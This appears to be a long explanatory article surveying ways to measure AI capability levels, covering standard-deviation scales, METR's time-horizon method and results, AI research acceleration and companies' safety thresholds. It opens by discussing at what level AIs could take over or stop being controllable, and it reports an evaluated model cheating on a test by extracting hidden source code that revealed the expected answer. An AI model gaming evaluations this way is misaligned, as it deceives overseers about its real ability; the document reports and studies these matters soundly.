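An AI might become able to take over well before it reached ASI on this scale. Greenblatt thinks that people probably could not use methods like today's to control AIs that are about 6 standard deviations above the human range and do the work of four billion people. At 4 standard deviations, the AIs "might just barely be controllable" with extensive human auditing and strict limits on their speed and number. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain, that level is a little over three tenfold gains above the best humans. These judgements are very uncertain, and they depend on both the number and ability of the copies, so no single point on the scale can be the takeover threshold.

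### Where the ruler runs out of people

All of these calculations extend the normal curve beyond the range of living people. The best of the eight billion people alive would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the median at any one task. The ASI in the example is 11.2 above, a level that about one person in 3 × 10²⁸ would reach. A normal curve that fits ordinary people well can still be badly wrong that far out, and no survey or exam could reveal the error.

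Parallel Earths do not completely solve this problem. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limits at 7 to 9 standard deviations, because a human brain can only do so much. If so, an AI above the limit would outperform 100% of people on any number of Earths. The normal curve converts 100% into infinity, so the December definition, taken literally, would give the same infinite score to every system better than any possible human. To avoid this, Greenblatt imagines that whatever causes ability to vary between people continues beyond the human limit. This allows higher scores, but they no longer describe how rare any possible person would be.

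Nobody can observe a system's score in this range, so in practice it has to be estimated indirectly. The example multiplies effective compute by a rate that researchers estimated mostly within the human range. The exam evidence covers little more than one tenfold gain, but the calculation extends it over six tenfold gains. GPT-4 also scored close to the maximum on one of the exams, and a model that reaches the maximum could be any distance above the highest level the exam can measure.

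Redwood Research describes an alternative that needs neither imaginary people nor effective compute. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers. Five more years at the same rate would add another 2.5 gaps of that size. Researchers could apply this method to any measure that keeps rising above human level, such as how much a researcher improves algorithms with a given amount of computation. But they would have to correct for any speed-up AI had already caused during those two years. The method also works only if AI moves through the human range in roughly the way people differ from one another, which is doubtful for systems with such uneven abilities.

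The same number of standard deviations can also correspond to very different increases in output in different professions. Suppose each standard deviation adds 10% to a person's output in one profession and doubles it in another. A system 7.4 standard deviations above the best person would count as ASI-level in both, but it would produce about twice as much as that person in the first profession and about 170 times as much in the second.

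AI research may be closer to the second kind, since the best researcher at a company seems to be much better than the median. Greenblatt takes this as a reason not to expect returns to ability to diminish immediately above the best humans, but warns that they could diminish sharply a little further up. The professions that matter for judging whether an AI could take over are those where extra ability still adds a lot, but we can observe how much it adds only within the human range.

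The human baseline can also rise. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target because better education and technology make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, so Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts in their definition to the technology of 2010. A definition that lets today's professionals use AI tools sets a higher bar than one that doesn't, and that bar rises as new models improve the tools.

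Uneven abilities make it hard to give a system a single level, even where human variation is a usable unit of measurement. A system might be 6 standard deviations above the best programmer, level with the best lawyer and well below a typical adult at understanding pictures. It would be close to ASI in programming but would not count as a TED-AI if many tasks required good vision.

Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model. They also suggest that the order in which a system acquires its abilities could matter for safety, for example if an AI becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning.

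## Levels counted in working time and team size

A scale based on differences between people can't measure an AI that has surpassed every possible person. Working time remains usable as a unit beyond that point, because an employer can always give an expert another month or hire a second expert to help. The AI's level is then the amount of human work needed to match it.

### How long an expert would need

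In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating AGI as a continuous range instead of a single threshold. He defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat them at answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in pictures and telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a startup, writing a new operating system or making a scientific discovery.

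The scale more or less ends at one year. According to *What is the t-AGI framework?*, a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most longer projects break up into shorter ones. An extension therefore adds team size. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats *n* experts working together for time *t*. Ngo describes superintelligence as roughly a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

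Working time and team size can't be merged into one number. A thousand experts working for a month and eight experts working for ten years both put in about 80 years of work, but a system might beat the first group and lose to the second. Such a system could be good at jobs that divide easily, such as checking a large body of code for errors, but poor at a long investigation in which each result determines the next experiment.

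The framework also works best if a system that is good at long tasks is good at short ones too. The leading systems of late 2026 can do programming that would take an engineer days, but they still fail questions about pictures that ordinary adults find easy, so there may be no single *t* at which such a system goes from winning to losing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ngo's definition came without a test. The evaluation nonprofit METR has since built one for a narrower question. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

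1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The AI makes six independent attempts at each task. A program scores them, and reviewers look for attempts that got a good score by cheating.
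3. METR fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures, plotted against the logarithm of task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an AI with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

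The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

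METR times skilled people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that employee's work.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The original study used 170 tasks, and people had at most eight hours for each attempt. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

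Newer models soon reached the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The larger set still had few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a result for Claude Opus 4.6 with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

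| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

Cotra, who works at METR, takes the direction of change seriously, though not the exact figure of 12 hours. In January her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low.

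Changing the tasks also changes the results. Between the two task sets, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The choice of curve also affects the results. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. METR also noted then that no task in the set took more than 30 hours, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

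In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

In November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On these tasks, recent models including GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The times humans need for the tasks are now mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is much less reliable than the 50-minute figure from early 2025.

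The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and true growth is faster than measured.

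Hours form a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice another, but equal multiples need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to infer from the trend that ability is accelerating.

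### Levels defined by organizations

METR compares an AI with one person at a time. Two AI companies have set levels that use groups. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages of progress:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a highly educated person
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
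5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

The fifth stage doesn't specify the size of the organization, which could be a bakery with five employees or a company with a million. The first three stages describe kinds of product more than amounts of ability, so a system can partly fit several of them. OpenAI has been more specific about AI research, where it has used working time as a measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

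Under Google DeepMind's definition, given by Genewein and colleagues, an ASI must outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, a group comparable in size to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. It must do so at virtually all tasks, and may itself consist of millions of copies.

Genewein and colleagues count the best result the group could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. Without that rule, an AI could pass some tests merely because crowds are bad at the task. For example, ten thousand people voting on chess moves might well lose to a program that the strongest player among them could beat.

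The experts are limited to the technology, education and textbooks of 2010, so they cannot build their own ASI to solve the problem. The limit also means that an AI from 2028 and one from 2035 would face the same opponents.

Genewein and colleagues kept a definition of ASI tied to a date, but they also considered one under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This alternative needs no date, but it could be much harder to meet, because people with AI tools may be able to contribute for a long time.

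Nobody can run the dated contest, since today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. An evaluator could use the historical record as a partial substitute, testing whether an AI given only what a field knew in 2010 can reach the field's 2020 results. But the scientists of that decade adopted new technology as it appeared and rarely all worked on one problem, so they don't match the group in the definition. The AI would also have to be trained without anything written after 2010.

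### Two hundred million hours

One could try to put the ASI definition on METR's scale by converting it to working hours. If 10,000 people, the low end of "tens of thousands", each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 200 million hours in ten years. An eight-hour horizon would have to grow by a factor of 25 million to match that, or about 25 doublings.

| Human effort | Hours | Doublings from eight hours |
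|---|---|---|
| One person for a week | 40 | 2.3 |
| One person for a year | 2,000 | 8.0 |
| One person for ten years | 20,000 | 11.3 |
| 100 people for ten years | 2 million | 17.9 |
| 10,000 people for ten years | 200 million | 24.6 |

About 22 doublings remain from the one-week horizon of late 2026. They would take just under seven years at 3.6 months each, or 13 years at the original seven months.

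I wouldn't put weight on either figure, and METR's own definition of a task shows the problem.

METR defines a task as a single piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one problem and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

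More than 13 of the 25 doublings come from the number of people, and people in a large group mostly work in parallel. Suppose the 200 million hours consist of a million separate 200-hour pieces, each easy for a supervisor to check. An AI with a 200-hour horizon could finish most of the project by running many copies and retrying the pieces that failed. Going from an eight-hour horizon to a 200-hour horizon takes fewer than five doublings.

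If just ten of those pieces depend on one another, and nobody can tell whether one is right before starting the next, an AI with a 50% chance at each would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Real projects fall between these two cases, and a project's total hours don't show where it falls. A large group also spends much of its time on meetings, duplicated work and waiting for other people's results, so an AI might match its output with far less work.

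### When the horizon becomes infinite

If an AI succeeds at more than half of tasks of every length, its success curve never falls to 50%, so its horizon is infinite. Any better system also has an infinite horizon, so the scale can't distinguish between them, just as percentiles can't distinguish between systems at 100%.

This is also an objection to extrapolating the trend. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite, so if AI is going to beat people at tasks of every length, growth has to speed up at some point. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, and counting 25 doublings, as in the example, would be the wrong method.

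METR replies that the data favour steady doubling. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date. This is good evidence about those years but weaker evidence about a later period in which AI does more of the research, because a curve can look exponential for a long time before it departs from that pattern.

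Another reply is that people fail at long tasks too. METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded. If most experts fail at a month-long task, an AI that matches those experts would usually fail at it too, and its horizon could be well under a month. An AI could therefore be above human level on long tasks and still have a finite horizon. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

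Requiring a higher success rate would postpone the problem, since an AI's 99% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How much computation the AI may use

An AI's chance of success depends partly on how long it can reason and how many attempts it gets. If an AI has a 20% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and correct answers are easy to recognise, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. The same model could therefore have a longer time horizon when given a larger budget. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, discusses whether progress has come from spending more to run the models.

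METR limits the computation in each run but checks that the limit is high enough for the model. Its results for GPT-5 suggest that repeated attempts help less than the simple calculation implies. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying would have helped mainly with another third, where its results varied.

Falling prices matter more over several years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An old model's horizon on a fixed budget could therefore grow even if the model didn't change. The relevant budget for judging danger is whatever the AI or its users could obtain, which may be much larger than an evaluator's.

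### Different horizons for different work

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people nevertheless share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, partly because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

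Even within one AI company's research, agents' success rates vary a lot by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

The investor and author Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the best-known charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside two companies with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. The horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

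The gap is probably real, though the comparison exaggerates it. A job that takes an OpenAI employee 16 minutes might take METR's newcomer much longer, and some of the jobs employees give to an AI may be impossible for anyone. Naam's longer figures are also extrapolated from a general index of ability, not measured directly by METR. But other tests on real work also suggest a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

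Some of METR's November tasks depended on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks that depend on judgement to estimate how quickly a time horizon for them would grow.

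## Levels counted by how much AI speeds up AI research

An AI can have a time horizon of a week in one kind of work and a few minutes in another, so its level depends on which work counts. Several writers think AI research counts most, because if AI makes that research much faster, more capable systems will follow soon, whatever the current ones are bad at. This uses Good's argument to measure an AI's level. It also removes the need to decide how much vision matters relative to mathematics, because a weakness matters only if it slows the research down.

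The measure doesn't directly cover hacking, persuasion or weapons design. Greenblatt, who worked out a detailed version of it, expects similar numbers for other research that people can do entirely on computers, as long as its results are as easy to measure and developers have put as much effort into training AI for it.

### Labour acceleration

Greenblatt calls the measure AI R&D labour acceleration. An AI accelerates labour threefold if its help is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AI, as having all the employees work three times faster. Such a system is a "3x AI", and the ladder continues upward with higher multiples. Several conditions fix the number:

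- The comparison is with staff who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.
- The company can spend as much on running its AI as it spends on salaries.
- The staff have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt to the AI.
- Faster research on computer hardware doesn't count.

Working ten times faster is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues, because a large group loses time to coordination. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares working faster to a time warp in which researchers get ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched Anthropic's recent speed-up.

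Greenblatt measures labour instead of the overall pace of progress because the pace also depends on things other than the AI's ability. If two companies use the same model, the one with far more chips will probably progress faster.

How intelligent a system seems is a poor guide to its level. Greenblatt originally guessed that an AI at one of the levels would feel about as smart as a weak junior engineer at Google. A commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 might already feel smarter than most new junior hires there. A model can seem that smart in conversation and still save its users little time.

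### TED-AI and its corrections

The level above the speedup multiples is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). In Greenblatt's definition, a TED-AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, works at least twice as fast and costs at most five times as much. The experts can use only AI from January 2023 or earlier, so that the AI isn't competing with itself.

The highest level is very generally superhuman AI, which is faster and much more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt considers this level much less precise. Labour acceleration also becomes less useful for describing systems that have made human labour obsolete, partly because it is hard to say what such systems would be like.

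Greenblatt has since corrected the ladder in three ways. The original definition required a TED-AI to cost half as much as a person. But once AI outperformed experts, wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers were roughly indifferent between hiring people and using AI, so AI might never meet that condition even after it had become better than everyone.

The ladder also lacked a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. Greenblatt now thinks this level probably comes before TED-AI, because a TED-AI can have no remaining weaknesses. An AI that was poor at understanding pictures might be able to run an AI laboratory by itself but not qualify as a TED-AI.

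Greenblatt's third correction excludes from the comparison knowledge that only a particular job can teach. For example, an engineer in the chip supply chain may know one operation in such detail that an AI would need a month of the engineer's help before it could do the work. Without this correction, a few unusual jobs could keep AI from counting as TED-AI until long after it had overtaken people at everything important.

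In terms of jobs, AI Futures describes TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the same preparation time and resources as in the group's definition of ASI. It doesn't have to do them all at once, because there might not be enough computers to run that many copies.

### Coders and researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast divides the same range into milestones and gives each a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means one week of work with AI improves an AI company's algorithms as much as five weeks without it.

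| Milestone | 2025 definition | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best coder, 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | does the same for all AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | leads the best researcher by twice the best researcher's lead over the median | 250 |
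| ASI | has a similar lead over the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The multipliers are judgements. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, then consider how a company could use that speed. Researchers could concentrate their computing power on the most valuable project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computation (1.2 to 2) and design more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5). Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply these gains, make a small deduction to allow for identical copies sharing the same blind spots, and get about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

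The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high, so they used surveys instead. In one, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computation. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computation. In another, eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave a median estimate that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. The survey-based methods gave 26 and 24, so the forecast uses 25. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are extrapolations from 25, well beyond anything the people surveyed had experienced.

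In December 2025, AI Futures made the early milestones less demanding. Its automated coder only has to replace all of a company's human coders and, using 5% of the company's computation, keep the project going as fast as they did without AI. The revised superhuman AI researcher must also match the best human's "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, but it no longer has to be 30 times faster or 30 times more numerous. A "superhuman AI researcher" in a forecast from April 2025 is therefore a considerably stronger system than one in a forecast from December.

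### What would happen without the staff

Cotra has proposed a test of full automation in which the leading AI company hypothetically dismisses all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, AI would count as having fully automated its research. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary, and a higher figure would make the milestone easier to reach.

Cotra also names three points along the way. AI reaches adequacy when research can continue without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and supremacy when research would go faster without people. Computer chess is already at supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong program.

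These points can be far from what labour acceleration suggests. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can produce, but without farmers there would be no harvest. Similarly, an AI could make researchers ten times faster and still get hopelessly stuck within weeks if they left. An AI that could carry on without them would be more dangerous, because people could no longer stop the research by refusing to do it.

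No company is likely to run the test, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely manage it. For the same reason, Cotra expects AIs to reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

### Why five times the labour is not five times the progress

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If their ideas come five times faster but the company has no more chips, each idea gets a fifth of the computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt that puts this into a formula:

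$$g = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $g$ is the pace of improvement in algorithms, $L$ is the amount of labour and $C$ is the computation available for experiments, each measured as a multiple of its starting value. If labour rises fivefold and computation stays the same, $g$ is 5 to the power 0.55, or about 2.4.

Overall AI progress speeds up even less, since part of it comes from training models with more computation. The last column assumes that better algorithms initially account for half of all progress and that training computation keeps growing at the same rate.

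| Labour acceleration | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 3.7 |

On these assumptions, AI must triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double overall progress, which requires a labour acceleration of about 7. Cotra uses a similar method, treating labour and computation as equally important, and gets 4 to 9. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 for late 2026, because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so AI must help more and more to maintain the faster pace.

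The exponents are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey figure is that a tenth of the computation leaves research at 40% of its speed, which implies an exponent of about 0.6 for labour. The formula also assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce computation by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If some experiments take a month no matter how much labour is available, the gains at the bottom of the table would be smaller.

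### Trials, surveys and counts

Researchers have to estimate labour acceleration from indirect evidence, because measuring it directly would require comparing a company with an identical one that used only the AI available in January 2023.

A controlled trial is the most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up particular tasks. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers work on their own projects and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. They were about 20% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models are much stronger now, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. An equivalent trial inside an AI company would have to keep some researchers off AI long enough to affect whole projects, which could put the company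 behind its competitors.

Surveys are much easier to run. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to the 10 that Cotra's calculation suggests. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the way Anthropic framed the survey could have influenced the answers. People also find it hard to imagine how long their work would take without a tool they use all day.

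Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the measured speedup depends on what one counts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

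The speed-up is therefore up to 2.8 times when measured by coding activity and 1.3 times when measured by finished releases. The result from He and colleagues is closer to a measure of coding activity. A developer told to double their number of code changes can also do so by splitting the same work into smaller changes, which reviewers would have no reason to reverse.

Anthropic's own count shows how much interpretation such figures need. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job, AI didn't help with the other half, and the two halves combine as labour and computation do in the formula above. The speed-up is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code also takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, which is roughly the central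 estimate from METR's trial, the speed-up falls to about 2.1. It would be lower still if much of the new code were for small conveniences that nobody would have written by hand, and higher if AI also helps with the other half of the job, as it probably does.

Researchers can also estimate the speedup from how quickly AI models improve. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment* found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

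Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. AI Futures had concluded in December 2025 that its earlier model overestimated how much AI would help before AI could automate coding.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, a conclusion Tadepalli disputes. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more computers for their experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

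Under the formula, tripling algorithmic progress takes about seven times the labour if computation for experiments stays fixed, but three times as much of each if computation grows in step with labour. The same doubling of overall progress could therefore come from a 7x AI or a 3x AI, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell which.

### Work that no employee would do

It is also hard to decide what counts as help. Companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AI models wrote, and use AI models to grade the answers. A commenter on Greenblatt's definition asked whether a company could have built its newest reasoning model for the same money with staff who worked twice as fast but couldn't use AI for either job. If not, an old model such as GPT-4.1 was already more than a 2x AI, although hardly anyone would describe it that way. No number of people could write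 that much training data, however fast they typed, so comparing AI with faster staff gives an absurdly high answer or no answer at all.

Greenblatt replied that the measure covers only work that employees do or would otherwise do, and admitted that this restriction makes the measure less precise. It's hard to say what employees would otherwise do, particularly once a company has organised its research around AI. Greenblatt suggested a narrower alternative that counts only research engineering, which controlled trials could in principle measure.

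The commenter then pointed out the opposite problem. An AI could score below 2x on the narrower measure because it was mediocre at ordinary engineering, yet be so good at mass-producing training tasks for other models that it set off very rapid progress. The commenter proposed sounding the alarm if *either* labour acceleration reached 2 or overall progress became more than 1.5 times as fast for any reason. The second condition would catch such an AI, but a large delivery of chips could also trigger it.

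### The thresholds that companies use

Anthropic faces the same choice between measuring labour and measuring progress, and its safety framework uses both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that the company will consider crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
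- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic explains that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. In its example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, the same tripling as in the formula.

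A threshold of exactly twofold acceleration invites arguments about small differences. In April 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. In its public August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that it had passed that point. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

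On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model had done so, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the policy covers expected as well as observed progress and Anthropic based its decision on future models. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

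Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and publish risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. It also recommends that every leading developer show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. However, it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy as current in December.

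The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds more junior than the assistant described in "High", but OpenAI can run many copies of it.

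The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. AI reached one if it substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

These thresholds are much further apart than they look. By the arithmetic above, doubling overall progress takes a labour acceleration of about 7, while multiplying it by five takes one of more than 50. Google DeepMind's word "substantially" could mean anything in between. Readers therefore can't compare companies' public statements about whether they have crossed their research thresholds without knowing the multiple and baseline year each company uses.

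### Computation thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used measures that are easier to count than research speedup, such as training compute and revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

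Before training begins, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, and an auditor can check the estimate against records of chips and running time. Neither has to imagine how a company would perform without AI. But the count measures what goes into a model, and two models with the same count can differ greatly in how much they help researchers. A video generator, for example, could exceed the threshold without speeding up AI research at all.

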